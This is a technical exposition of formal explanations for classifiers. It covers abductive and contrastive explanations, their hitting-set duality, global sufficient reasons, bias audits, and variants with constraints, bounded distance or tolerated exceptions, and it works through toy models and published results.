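However, the global list has to be complete. The only contrastive explanation of (1, 0, 0, 2) is {1}, because removing its gills is enough to change its class. Marques-Silva's table of counterexamples lacks {x1=0, x4=2}, so if we used it, we would wrongly get {1, 2} and {1, 4}.

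### Conditions that guarantee and conditions that exclude

Every condition that guarantees a class conflicts on at least one feature with every condition that excludes that class. If two such conditions were compatible, we could combine them and fill in the remaining features arbitrarily. The classifier would then have to both assign the class to the resulting input and not assign it, which is impossible. Ignatiev and colleagues prove this in their 2019 paper and say that such conditions "break" each other. The argument doesn't use minimality, so it also holds for weak explanations.

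The features on which the conditions for class 0 in the animal list contradict one another are:

| | {x1=0, x2=1} | {x1=0, x4=0} | {x1=0, x4=2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {x1=1} | x1 | x1 | x1 |
| {x2=0, x4=1} | x2 | x4 | x4 |

The 2019 paper also notes that the complete list of conditions that guarantee a class determines the complete list of conditions that exclude it, and vice versa. The guaranteeing conditions are the minimal consistent partial assignments that contradict every excluding condition, and the same holds with the two kinds swapped. Contradicting every excluding condition is enough because, if an assignment didn't guarantee the class, some input of another class would agree with it. Dropping values from that input would then produce an excluding condition that the assignment didn't contradict.

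For example, we can use the two conditions that guarantee class 0 to find the conditions that exclude it. Each excluding condition must contradict both. Contradicting {x1=1} requires x1=0, and contradicting {x2=0, x4=1} requires x2=1, x4=0 or x4=2. The excluding conditions are therefore {x1=0, x2=1}, {x1=0, x4=0} and {x1=0, x4=2}. Ordinary hitting sets of features are not enough here because x4 has three values, so there are two ways to contradict x4=1.

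Ignatiev and colleagues illustrated the conflict with neural networks that distinguish handwritten fives from sixes. They chose a patch of 20 pixels in an image of a five, made every pixel black or white, and kept the rest of the image fixed. Twenty conditions guaranteed "five", each by setting a single pixel in the patch to black. Only one condition excluded "five", and it set all 20 pixels to white, so it contradicted each of the others. For a six with a patch of seven pixels, the colors were reversed. These conditions hold only while the rest of the image stays the same, so they are global only within the patch.

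### What follows for single features

A feature belongs to some local abductive explanation of an instance exactly when it belongs to some local contrastive one. A minimal hitting set can't contain a feature that occurs in none of the sets it hits, because it would still hit them all without that feature. For the instance (1, 0, 0, 1), gills, teeth and length occur in explanations of both kinds, and the beak occurs in neither. One can therefore check whether a feature is relevant to a prediction using whichever kind is easier to compute.

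If a single feature i forms a contrastive explanation {i}, every abductive explanation must contain i to hit it. Conversely, if every abductive explanation contains i, then {i} hits them all and is a contrastive explanation. In the rule set, changing y alone changes the class of (1, 1, 1), and both of its abductive explanations contain y. The features that Marques-Silva calls necessary for a prediction are therefore those that can change it on their own. One can find them by varying one feature at a time, without computing any abductive explanation.

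The same holds in the other direction. Gills alone guarantee the class of (1, 0, 0, 1), so every contrastive explanation of that animal includes gills.

### What one instance leaves open

A complete global list yields the explanations of every instance of the class, but the explanations of a single instance are not enough to recover the list. The instance (1, 1, 1) has the explanations {x=1, y=1} and {y=1, z=1}. The global list also contains {x=0, z=1}, which guarantees class 1 but does not explain this instance because x is 1 here.

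No method could recover the missing condition from the explanations of (1, 1, 1) alone, because a different model can have the same explanations. Suppose a model gives class 1 if y=1 and at least one of x and z is 1. For (1, 1, 1), it has the same abductive explanations as the rule set, {x, y} and {y, z}, and therefore the same contrastive ones. But this model gives (0, 0, 1) class 0, while the rule set gives it class 1.

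The two abductive explanations of (1, 0, 0, 1) happen to give all the conditions that guarantee class 0 in the animal list, but they do not show that there are no others. Collecting the abductive explanations of every input in the class, and attaching each input's values to the features in its explanations, produces the complete global list, because each global explanation applies to at least one input. However, there are usually far too many inputs to do this.

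### From faulty circuits to classifiers

The hitting-set argument comes from research on finding faults in machines. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a logical description of how a system should behave and an observation that conflicts with it. A conflict set is a set of components that can't all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that the observation is consistent with the description if these are faulty and the rest work.

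Reiter's example is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it gives 1 and 0. If X1 and X2 both worked, the sum digit would be right, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. If X1, A2 and O1 all worked, the carry digit would be right, so {X1, A2, O1} is another. The diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of these two conflict sets, {X1}, {X2, O1} and {X2, A2}. He proves that the diagnoses are always the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

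To apply the theorem to a classifier, we treat each feature as a component that "works" if it keeps the instance's value, and we suppose that we observe a class other than c. The features can't all be working, because the instance itself has class c. A minimal conflict set is then a local abductive explanation, and a diagnosis is a local contrastive one. Marques-Silva spells out this translation but concedes that it can seem somewhat artificial.

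The 2020 paper uses a related form of the theorem for sets of logical constraints that can't all hold at once. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves the duality for inputs with some values left open, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves it for explanations that consider only inputs within a chosen distance of the instance.

### The experiments of 2020

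Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to list every explanation of both kinds for 17,811 predictions from six datasets. The models were boosted trees, with 50 trees per class and at most three tests on each path.

| Dataset | Abductive explanations per prediction | Average size | Contrastive explanations per prediction | Average size | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 9.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
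| Lending | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 16.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS | 2.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| German credit | 59.2 | 7.5 | 66.8 | 3.6 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | 8.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

On all six datasets, contrastive explanations were more numerous but shorter. The researchers suggest that users may prefer them for their brevity, but didn't test this. They also conclude that listing all explanations is practical, which is fair for models of this size. However, listing them for the slowest German credit prediction took 193 seconds, and the researchers had to reduce the spam dataset to ten words per email.

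Their other experiment compared contrastive explanations with SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each feature contributes to a prediction. One model distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and another distinguished threes from fives. For each of 100 images per model, the researchers collected the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations, an average of 60 pixels per image for the first model and 38 for the second. They compared these with the same number of pixels with the strongest SHAP scores. The two sets shared 40% of their pixels for the first model and 60% for the second. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from all 784 pixels, would share on average only about 8% and 5%. These baselines are somewhat too low because a model may never use many of the pixels. But the second model's 50 small trees can test up to 350 pixels, and random sets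 drawn from 350 would still share only 11% on average.

The contrastive explanations also helped show why SHAP had marked certain edge pixels in an image of a real six. Changing any one of them could make the model classify the image as fake. The image generator sometimes left gray pixels at the edges, which are rare in real images, and the model had apparently learned to associate them with fakes. By the duality, every abductive explanation of this prediction must include all of those edge pixels, even though they are unrelated to the shape of a six.

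### Building global rules from local explanations

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) combines local explanations from many inputs into rules for each class. The models it explains classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A Simple Graph Convolution (SGC) mixes each node's features with those of its neighbors, here up to two links away, and computes a weighted sum for each class. In the citation networks, a feature records whether a paper contains a certain word.

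A local explanation in this study is a set S of pairs, each consisting of a paper and a word it contains. If δ is the amount that a pair adds to the predicted class's lead over a rival class, then S must satisfy, for every rival,

Σ (pairs in S) δ + Σ (pairs outside S) min(0, δ) ≥ 0

The second sum covers the worst case, in which every outside pair that helps the predicted class is removed and every one that hurts it stays. Cavalcante and Rocha start with all the pairs and drop one at a time as long as the condition holds. They allow words to be removed but not added, so the guarantee covers fewer inputs than that of an ordinary abductive explanation.

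These local explanations can't serve directly as rules for other nodes, because each node has its own neighbors. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore replace the pairs with statements such as "this word occurs in the node's explanation at a distance of one link". They train a decision tree with at most 12 tests per path to predict the class the SGC assigns from these statements, and each path becomes a rule. They compare these rules with those from LogicXGNN, an earlier rule-extraction method, under the same depth limit. Fidelity is the share of test nodes for which the rules give the same class as the model.

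| Dataset | Nodes | Median size of a local explanation | Rules | Fidelity | LogicXGNN rules | LogicXGNN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 700 | 2 | 6 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 32 | 77 | 90.7% | 318 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 35 | 72 | 83.5% | 445 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 292 | 31 | 99.9% | 153 | 69.7% |

The new rules also applied more widely. In the three citation networks, the ten broadest rules covered 80% to 99% of the nodes, compared with 20% to 53% for LogicXGNN. They were also much shorter than the local explanations, averaging between four and ten conditions in these networks.

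The rules are not global abductive explanations, however. Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the rules don't guarantee the class, and on Citeseer the rules disagree with the model for about one test node in six. Their conditions also refer to a node's explanation rather than its input, so applying a rule to a new node requires first running the model and explaining its prediction. That explanation contains information about the predicted class, because the procedure keeps only pairs that favor that class over at least one rival. This probably makes the class easier for the tree to predict. LogicXGNN doesn't start from such explanations, so it is unclear how much of the difference in fidelity comes from better rules.

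## A second meaning of global: one feature set for every input

The global explanations discussed so far are partial assignments tied to a class, such as "gills guarantee class 0". Some researchers use "global" for something else, a single set of features that has to work for every input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, wanted to compare the difficulty of explaining one prediction with that of explaining a whole model. They therefore took the local definitions and required them to hold everywhere. A set of features S is a global sufficient reason if

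∀x ∀z [ (zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S) → κ(z) = κ(x) ]

and a global contrastive reason if

∀x ∃z [ (zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i outside S) ∧ κ(z) ≠ κ(x) ]

Two inputs that agree on a global sufficient reason always have the same class. If S is a global contrastive reason, any input can be given a different class by changing only features in S. Neither definition refers to a particular class or to feature values. Neither requires minimality, so the set of all features meets both conditions for any model that predicts more than one class. Adding features to a set preserves either property, so it is again enough to test minimality by removing one feature at a time.

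### Choosing the features before the values

A global abductive explanation specifies both features and their values, and it covers only the inputs that match. In the animal list, {x1=1} guarantees class 0 for the 12 animals with gills and implies nothing about the other 12. A global sufficient reason specifies only the features, which must determine the class whatever values an input has. The set {1} is not a global sufficient reason, because without gills the class can be 1, as for (0, 0, 0, 0), or 0, as for (0, 0, 0, 1).

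The only minimal global sufficient reason of the animal list is {1, 2, 4}. Each of these features can change the class of some animal by itself:

- Gills (x1) turn (0, 1, 0, 0) from class 1 to class 0.
- Many teeth (x2) turn (0, 0, 0, 1) from class 0 to class 1.
- The middle length (x4) turns (0, 0, 0, 0) from class 1 to class 0.

If a set leaves out one of these features, the two animals in the corresponding pair agree on every feature in the set but have different classes. The beak never affects the class, so {1, 2, 4} is sufficient for every animal.

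*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) describes such a feature set as dividing the input space into regions, one for each combination of values. For a loan model, income and debt might give regions such as "high income, low debt". A set is a global sufficient reason exactly when no region contains two classes. The set {1, 2, 4} gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 regions, seven with class 0 and five with class 1. Each region corresponds to a partial assignment that guarantees a class, but none of these 12 assignments is subset-minimal, because the global abductive explanations of the animal list have only one or two values each.

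The minimal global contrastive reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 4}. If we can change gills and teeth, we can give any animal class 0 by adding gills, or class 1 by removing gills and giving it many teeth. If we can change gills and length, we can get class 0 by adding gills, or class 1 by removing gills and choosing the shortest length. Changing gills alone is not enough, because an animal with few teeth and the middle length has class 0 with or without gills. Changing teeth and length is not enough for an animal with gills.

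The set of features is the same for every input, but the new values that change the class vary between inputs. No single choice of new values for {1, 2} could change the class of every animal, because some animals already have those values. A global contrastive reason therefore has to be a set of features without values, whereas a global contrastive explanation such as {x1=1}, which excludes class 1, has to include values.

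| | Explanations of a class | Feature sets for every input |
|---|---|---|
| What one chooses | features and their values | features only |
| Inputs covered | those that match the values | all |
| What is enough for a class | {x1=1} and {x2=0, x4=1} for class 0; {x1=0, x2=1}, {x1=0, x4=0} and {x1=0, x4=2} for class 1 | {1, 2, 4} |
| What rules out or changes a class | the same five conditions, with the classes swapped | {1, 2} and {1, 4} |

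A global sufficient reason can be larger than any explanation of a single prediction. In the three-feature rule set, two features are enough to explain any one prediction, but which two depends on the input, so the only global sufficient reason is {x, y, z}.

### One name for three notions

The terminology is not settled. Bassan and colleagues call a partial assignment that guarantees a class an "absolute" sufficient reason, to distinguish it from their own notion. *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2026) instead uses "global sufficient reason" for a condition that guarantees a class, and also allows the condition to compare features with one another. In this sense, "x1=1" is a global sufficient reason for class 0. For Amgoud and Cooper, a global sufficient reason rules a class out, so "x1=1" is one against class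 1. Below, "global sufficient reason" always means a set of features that is sufficient at every input.

Geibinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of global explanation: "conditional" ones, which explain any instance that satisfies them, and "categorical" ones, which explain the whole classifier. Global abductive explanations are conditional. The set {1, 2, 4} doesn't fit either description well, because it applies to every animal unconditionally, but someone who knew only this set couldn't classify any of them.

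### Why the minimal global sufficient reason is unique

One prediction can have hundreds of thousands of local abductive explanations, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. We can show this by identifying the set of features in that reason. A model depends on a feature if it assigns different classes to some pair of inputs that differ only on that feature. Let D be the set of all features the model depends on.

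Every global sufficient reason must contain D. If it left out a feature in D, the two inputs for that feature would agree on every feature in the set but have different classes.

D is also a global sufficient reason itself. If two inputs x and z agree on D, we can turn x into z by changing the features outside D one at a time. Each step changes a single feature that the model doesn't depend on, so the class stays the same. Therefore x and z have the same class.

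D is thus a global sufficient reason, and every other global sufficient reason contains it. This makes D the only minimal one and the only minimum one. Bassan and colleagues point out that dropping unneeded features one at a time therefore leads to D regardless of the order, whereas the order can affect the result for a single prediction.

Their own proof instead shows that the features shared by two global sufficient reasons, S₁ and S₂, also form a global sufficient reason. Suppose x and z agree on the shared features. We can then build a hybrid input that has the values of x on S₁ and the values of z on S₂. The hybrid has the same class as x because it agrees with x on S₁, and the same class as z because it agrees with z on S₂. So x and z have the same class.

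This argument doesn't work for explanations of a single prediction. For the animal (1, 0, 0, 1), both {1} and {2, 4} are sufficient, but they share no feature, and the empty set is not sufficient. The hybrid would have this animal's value on gills and another animal's values on teeth and length. {2, 4} guarantees the class when there are few teeth and the length is in the middle, but not when these features have other values, whereas a global sufficient reason must determine the class whatever values its features have.

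Both proofs assume that every combination of values is possible. The inputs between x and z, or the hybrid input, may be combinations that no real object has, but the model must still assign them a class and the definition must still include them. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features that always have the same value, and the class is that value. If only (0, 0) and (1, 1) count as inputs, {1} and {2} are both minimal global sufficient reasons. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) would require passing through (0, 1) or (1, 0), and neither is an input. The proofs don't require yes-or-no features or two classes. Bassan and colleagues state their definitions for that case but note that uniqueness also holds for numerical features.

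Global contrastive reasons need not be unique. The sets {1, 2} and {1, 4} share only gills, and changing gills alone doesn't always change the class. The definition requires only that some new values for the features in a set change the class. Different sets can do this in different ways, so the features they share may not be enough on their own.

The two notions can differ widely, as they do for the majority vote of 21 yes-or-no features. The model depends on every vote, so its only global sufficient reason is the set of all 21. A set of votes is a global contrastive reason if at most ten votes are outside it, because ten votes cannot form a majority. The minimal global contrastive reasons are therefore the sets of 11 votes, the same 352,716 sets that explain a unanimous vote.

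### How these sets relate to local explanations

Since a set is sufficient for one input exactly when it hits all of that input's local contrastive explanations, a global sufficient reason must share a feature with every local contrastive explanation of every input. In the same way, a global contrastive reason must share a feature with every local abductive explanation of every input. Bassan and colleagues conclude that:

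- a smallest hitting set of all the local contrastive explanations is a minimum global sufficient reason, and
- a smallest hitting set of all the local abductive explanations is a minimum global contrastive reason.

The same holds for minimal sets in place of minimum ones. (A lemma in their appendix has the two collections the wrong way round, but the theorem states them correctly.)

To check this on the animal list, we need the explanations of all 24 animals:

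| Animals | Number | Class | Local abductive explanations | Local contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gills, few teeth, middle length | 2 | 0 | {1}, {2, 4} | {1, 2}, {1, 4} |
| all others with gills | 10 | 0 | {1} | {1} |
| no gills, few teeth, middle length | 2 | 0 | {2, 4} | {2}, {4} |
| no gills, many teeth, middle length | 2 | 1 | {1, 2} | {1}, {2} |
| no gills, many teeth, other length | 4 | 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 4} | {1}, {2, 4} |
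| no gills, few teeth, other length | 4 | 1 | {1, 4} | {1}, {4} |

The last column contains {1}, {2} and {4}, so a set that hits every entry must contain all three features, and {1, 2, 4} is enough. The column of abductive explanations contains {1}, so the set must include gills, and {2, 4}, so it must also include teeth or length. Both {1, 2} and {1, 4} meet these requirements, and each also hits the entries {1, 2} and {1, 4} in that column.

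If we already have the global abductive explanations, we can remove the values from them and keep only the features, without going through the inputs. The five explanations in the animal list reduce to the feature sets {1}, {2, 4}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The minimal hitting sets of these four sets are the minimal global contrastive reasons, and the union of the four sets is the minimal global sufficient reason.

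We can't recover an individual input's contrastive explanations from a single feature set for all inputs, because that set doesn't record which features each input needed. For example, the minimal hitting sets of {1, 2, 4} are {1}, {2} and {4}, but (1, 0, 0, 1) has the contrastive explanations {1, 2} and {1, 4}.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate their theorem with {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} as the complete list of local contrastive explanations, whose smallest hitting set is {2, 4}. The example shows how hitting sets work, but no model can have this list if all combinations of values are possible. {1, 3, 5} is also a minimal hitting set, and the theorem allows only one. In a list that a model can have, every feature on which the model depends also appears as a set of its own, as in the last column of the table, so there is only one minimal hitting set.

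### Necessary and redundant features

A prediction's necessary features are those that every local abductive explanation of it contains. Bassan and colleagues also define redundant features, which no local abductive explanation contains and which Marques-Silva calls "irrelevant". Many features, such as the gills of (1, 0, 0, 1), are neither necessary nor redundant.

They call a feature globally redundant if it is redundant for every input, and prove that every other feature is necessary for at least one input. The features that are necessary for at least one input make up the minimal global sufficient reason, because a feature is necessary for an input exactly when changing it alone can change the class. In the animal list, gills, teeth and length are each necessary for some animal, and the beak is globally redundant.

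If every combination of values is possible, features that are each globally redundant can also be ignored all at once. This may not hold for features that are redundant for a single prediction. For (1, 0, 0, 1), we can free either the gills or the teeth without losing the guarantee, but not both.

A globally necessary feature is necessary for every input. Whatever values the other features have, some change to it alone must change the class, so the feature forms a global contrastive reason by itself. The animal list has no such feature. Gills come closest, but they are not necessary for the four animals with few teeth and the middle length. In a parity model, which predicts class 1 if an odd number of features equal 1, every feature is globally necessary.

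### Finding out what a model uses

The minimal global sufficient reason helps check whether a model ever uses a feature it shouldn't, such as a person's ethnicity. Bassan and colleagues connect it with the work of Darwiche and Hirth, who call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change the outcome, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. A classifier is unbiased in this sense exactly when all the protected features are globally redundant.

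Darwiche and Hirth give an example with five yes-or-no features. A college admits applicants who have passed an entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: they have applied before, have good grades, have work experience or come from a rich hometown. Susan has passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time. The decision to admit her is not biased, because with her grades she would be admitted even if she did not come from a rich hometown.

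However, her case is enough to prove that the classifier is biased. One of her two local abductive explanations is the exam and the hometown. Since it is subset-minimal, the exam alone doesn't guarantee admission, so the college rejects some applicant who passed the exam but would be admitted with a rich hometown. In general, a feature in any local abductive explanation of any input is also in the minimal global sufficient reason. One local explanation can therefore prove that the model uses a feature, but proving that it never does requires a claim about all inputs.

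Such an audit gives only a yes or no for each feature. In this example, the minimal global sufficient reason contains all five features, although the hometown can change the decision for only two of the 32 possible applicants, while the exam can change it for 30. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) criticizes the strict definition because the set often includes nearly all the features and is then not very informative. This matters less to an auditor checking one protected feature than to someone who wants a short summary of the model.

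Finding that a protected attribute is globally redundant does not show that a model is fair. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) discusses "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a prediction is fair if it ignores the protected attribute. Ignoring the attribute excludes direct bias, but a model can still discriminate indirectly through related features. For example, a lender's model might never use ethnicity but rely on an applicant's postcode. Ethnicity would then be globally redundant even if the postcode largely revealed it.

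Global contrastive reasons suit questions about control over predictions. If people can misreport the features in such a set, they can change the prediction for any input, whatever its other features are. For example, someone who could falsify both gills and teeth could change the class of any animal in the list, but someone who could falsify only teeth and length could not change the class of an animal that has gills.

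We cannot tell from any of these sets when the model predicts a particular class. In an example from Calautti and colleagues, a bank's model considers employment, income, debt and credit history. It approves a loan whenever the applicant has stable employment and either has both debt and a good credit history or has neither. An applicant can act on this condition. They could not learn from a list of the features the model uses whether having no debt helps, because that depends on their credit history.

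## When some inputs cannot occur or exceptions are allowed

All the definitions so far quantify over every combination of feature values, including combinations that cannot occur. A single impossible input can therefore invalidate a guarantee about the prediction or serve as the example showing that the prediction can change. Researchers have relaxed the definitions by excluding impossible inputs, considering only inputs close to the instance, or accepting guarantees that hold for most inputs.

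### Leaving out impossible inputs

Suppose no animal has both gills (x1) and a beak (x3). Six of the 24 inputs to the animal list then cannot occur. The model still gives them a class, but explanations can ignore it. If C(x) means that x is possible, a set of features X is a weak local abductive explanation under the constraint if

∀x [ C(x) ∧ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = c ]

A contrastive explanation now needs a witness that is possible. For (0, 0, 1, 2), which has a beak but no gills, both lists change:

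| Explanations of (0, 0, 1, 2) | All inputs | Possible inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Local abductive | {1, 4} | {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
| Local contrastive | {1}, {4} | {4}, {1, 3} |

The beak now appears in an explanation even though the model doesn't use it. An animal with a beak has no gills, so a beak and the greatest length guarantee class 1 among the possible animals. {1} is no longer a contrastive explanation, because adding gills without removing the beak gives an impossible input. Removing the beak as well gives (1, 0, 0, 2), which has class 0. The two lists are still each other's minimal hitting sets, since the argument for this duality works for any collection of inputs that contains the instance.

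Class 1 also gains three global abductive explanations: {x3=1, x2=1}, {x3=1, x4=0} and {x3=1, x4=2}. The global definition must also require here that at least one possible input agrees with the condition. Otherwise {x1=1, x3=1} would guarantee both classes, because no possible animal agrees with it.

Another earlier result needs rewording. Without constraints, a condition that guarantees a class and a condition that excludes it always give different values to at least one feature. With the constraint, {x1=1} guarantees class 0 and {x3=1, x2=1} excludes it, but they share no feature. They are incompatible only because the constraint rules out every input that satisfies both.

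The minimal global sufficient reason is still {1, 2, 4}, because knowing that an animal has no beak doesn't settle whether it has gills. But if every animal has exactly one of the two, either feature determines the other, so {2, 3, 4} is a second minimal global sufficient reason.

### Choosing explanations by their coverage

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2023) distinguish integrity constraints, such as "men cannot be pregnant", from dependency constraints, such as "anyone who is pregnant is a woman". They argue that earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Gorji and Rubin, removed impossible inputs but ignored the dependencies among the inputs that remained. In one of their examples, a model gives class 1 exactly when f1=0, and f2=0 is possible only if f1=0. So for the input (0, 0), {f2} is an abductive explanation as well as {f1}, even though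 the model uses only f1.

Dependencies can also produce huge numbers of explanations. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and its class is simply the value of the last one. The constraint is that the last feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 19 are. If all the features are 1, the last feature alone explains the class, but so does any set of ten others, which makes 92,378 further explanations. (Cooper and Amgoud give a formula that yields twice this number because it chooses from all 20 features.)

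Their remedy compares explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs that agree with them. With gills and beak never together, {x1=0, x4=2} covers four possible animals, and {x3=1, x4=2} covers only two of those four. The first explanation applies wherever the second does and also elsewhere, so the second one goes. This gives a catalogue of explanation types, shown here for (0, 0, 1, 2) under the two constraints:

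| Type | What it requires | Never both gills and beak | Exactly one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | guarantee over all inputs, subset-minimal | {1, 4} | {1, 4} |
| Constrained | guarantee over possible inputs, subset-minimal | {1, 4}, {3, 4} | {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
| Coverage-based | guarantee over possible inputs, and no other such explanation covers the same inputs and more | {1, 4} | {1, 4}, {3, 4}, {1, 3, 4} |
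| Minimal coverage-based | coverage-based, and no smaller part of it is | {1, 4} | {1, 4}, {3, 4} |
| Preferred | one minimal coverage-based explanation for each coverage | {1, 4} | either {1, 4} or {3, 4} |

Cooper and Amgoud also list seven properties that explanations should have. For example, no explanation should contain an unnecessary value, follow from another explanation or cover the same inputs as another. Of the types they study, only the preferred one has all seven properties.

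The last column shows a limit of this remedy. If gills and beak determine each other, their explanations cover the same animals, and a preferred explanation may mention the beak instead of the gills. Coverage depends only on how the model classifies possible inputs, so it can't show which of two interchangeable features the model uses. This is harmless for someone who wants to predict the model's output but a serious problem for an audit, because a lender whose model used ethnicity could explain every refusal by another feature that happened to determine ethnicity. The auditor should keep the impossible inputs, since only they separate the two features.

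Coverage also makes the search harder. Cooper and Amgoud prove that checking whether a constrained explanation is coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP, because one must rule out every other condition that might cover more. They therefore propose considering only a sample of inputs, which amounts to treating all others as impossible. With m inputs and n features, finding an abductive explanation then takes time proportional to at most mn², or m²n² if it has to be coverage-based. This method also works for models whose inner workings are unknown.

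The drawback is that explanations for different classes can conflict. If a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs, a platypus meets both conditions. Neither explanation looks wrong in a sample that contains no platypus.

Someone also has to supply the constraints. In their 2026 paper on counterfactuals, Ignatiev and colleagues mention work that extracts constraints from data. A rule that happened to hold in the data can then exclude inputs that do occur.

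### Considering only nearby inputs

A different restriction keeps only the inputs within a distance ε of the instance, as in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*. A set X is then a weak local abductive explanation if

∀x [ (xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X) ∧ ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε → κ(x) = c ]

where ‖x − v‖ is the distance between x and the instance v. Contrastive explanations need a witness within the same distance, and the hitting-set duality still holds.

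Suppose the distance is the number of features that differ, and only one feature may change. The animal (0, 1, 1, 0) has no gills, many teeth, a beak and the shortest length, and its class is 1. Its ordinary abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 4}, because an animal without gills gets class 0 only if it has both few teeth and the middle length. This animal would need two changes to reach that combination. When only one is allowed, gaining gills is the only change that can alter its class, so the abductive explanation shrinks to {1}.

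With this distance, the contrastive explanations are the ordinary ones with at most ε features, since every feature in a subset-minimal contrastive explanation has to change. There may be none. For example, no single change alters the class of (1, 0, 0, 1), so the empty set is its abductive explanation at distance 1. The same is true of the unanimous vote of 21 up to distance 10. The restriction has no effect when ε equals the number of features.

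Numerical features can make the difference larger. In the paper's example, a classifier assigns class 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), the only ordinary explanation contains all three features, because x₂ or x₃ could grow without limit if it were left free. If the changes can total at most 1, fixing x₁ alone is enough, so {1} is an explanation, since x₂ + x₃ can't exceed 3.

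The paper claims that the number of abductive explanations never falls as the distance grows, but one of its own examples contradicts this. At the smaller distance, the class changes only if two features change together, so each of the two alone is an abductive explanation. At the larger distance, changing either feature is enough to change the class, so the only abductive explanation contains both.

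This restriction is useful mainly because it allows existing fast tools that search for adversarial examples to do the checking. The features are freed one at a time, and the tool searches for an adversarial example after each one. If it finds one, the feature just freed has to stay fixed. This takes one search per feature, whereas earlier formal methods could handle only neural networks with a few tens of units. But the explanation is guaranteed to hold only within the chosen distance.

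Global conditions such as {x1=0, x2=1} have no instance to measure a distance from, so the restriction has no direct equivalent for them. The restriction can apply to feature sets defined over every input, because each input serves as the instance in turn. But for global sufficient reasons, allowing only one feature to change makes no difference, because single-feature changes already determine the minimal global sufficient reason.

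### Guarantees with exceptions

We can also keep all the inputs and tolerate some exceptions. For an instance v and a set of features S, the share of completions that keep the class is

(number of inputs that agree with v on S and have class κ(v)) ÷ (number of inputs that agree with v on S)

Bassan and colleagues call this the completion count in their 2024 paper. It equals 1 exactly when S is a weak local abductive explanation. For (0, 0, 1, 2), fixing x1=0 leaves 12 inputs, 10 of which have class 1, so the completion count is 5/6. {x1=0} is also an approximate global condition for class 1, with the same value of 5/6.

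Allowing exceptions can make explanations much shorter. When all 21 voters vote 1, guaranteeing the majority result requires holding 11 votes fixed. If the remaining votes are equally likely to be 0 or 1, holding six votes at 1 keeps the result in 94% of cases, and holding nine keeps it in 99.7%.

The figures depend on how likely the inputs are, so one can draw the other features from a probability distribution instead of counting all combinations equally. If impossible inputs have probability 0, this approach handles both constraints and exceptions. In the animal list, fixing x3=1 gives class 1 with probability 5/12 if all 24 inputs are equally likely. If gills and beak never occur together and the 18 possible inputs are equally likely, the probability rises to 5/6.

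The corresponding measure for the whole model is an average. Draw an input x, then draw another input z that agrees with x on S, and ask how often the two have the same class:

E over x [ Pr over z ( κ(z) = κ(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ]

For S = {1} in the animal list with all inputs equally likely, the result is

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × [ (5/6)² + (1/6)² ] = 31/36, or about 86%.

The first half covers the animals with gills, which always get class 0. Among the others, both inputs have class 1 with probability (5/6)² and class 0 with probability (1/6)². The average does not show that gills explain very little for the two animals with no gills, few teeth and the middle length, because these have class 0 and only 1/6 of the animals without gills do.

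### When fixing another feature lowers the share

A set of features that is sufficient without exceptions stays sufficient when more features are added. When exceptions are allowed, however, fixing another of an instance's features can lower the share of matching inputs that have the instance's class. In the three-feature rule set, which gives class 1 if x=1 and y=1 or if x=0 and z=1, the input (1, 1, 0) has class 1. With nothing fixed, half of the eight inputs have class 1. Fixing z=0 lowers the share to a quarter, because z=0 rules out class 1 whenever x=0.

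This breaks the method of removing one feature at a time. Suppose x and y each have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the class is 1 if both of them are 1 or neither is. For the input (1, 1), fixing both features gives a share of 1, and fixing either one alone gives 1/3. Fixing nothing gives 5/9, because five of the nine inputs have class 1. If we require a share of at least 1/2, we can't remove either feature by itself, yet the empty set meets the requirement. The empty set is also a poor explanation, since it reflects only that class 1 is more common.

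The global average can't fall in this way. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues prove this for any distribution. Take a group of inputs that agree on S, and let an additional yes-or-no feature split it into two parts with probabilities P₀ and P₁. If the shares of class 1 in the parts are g₀ and g₁, the chance that two inputs from the group have the same class rises by

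2 P₀ P₁ (g₁ − g₀)²

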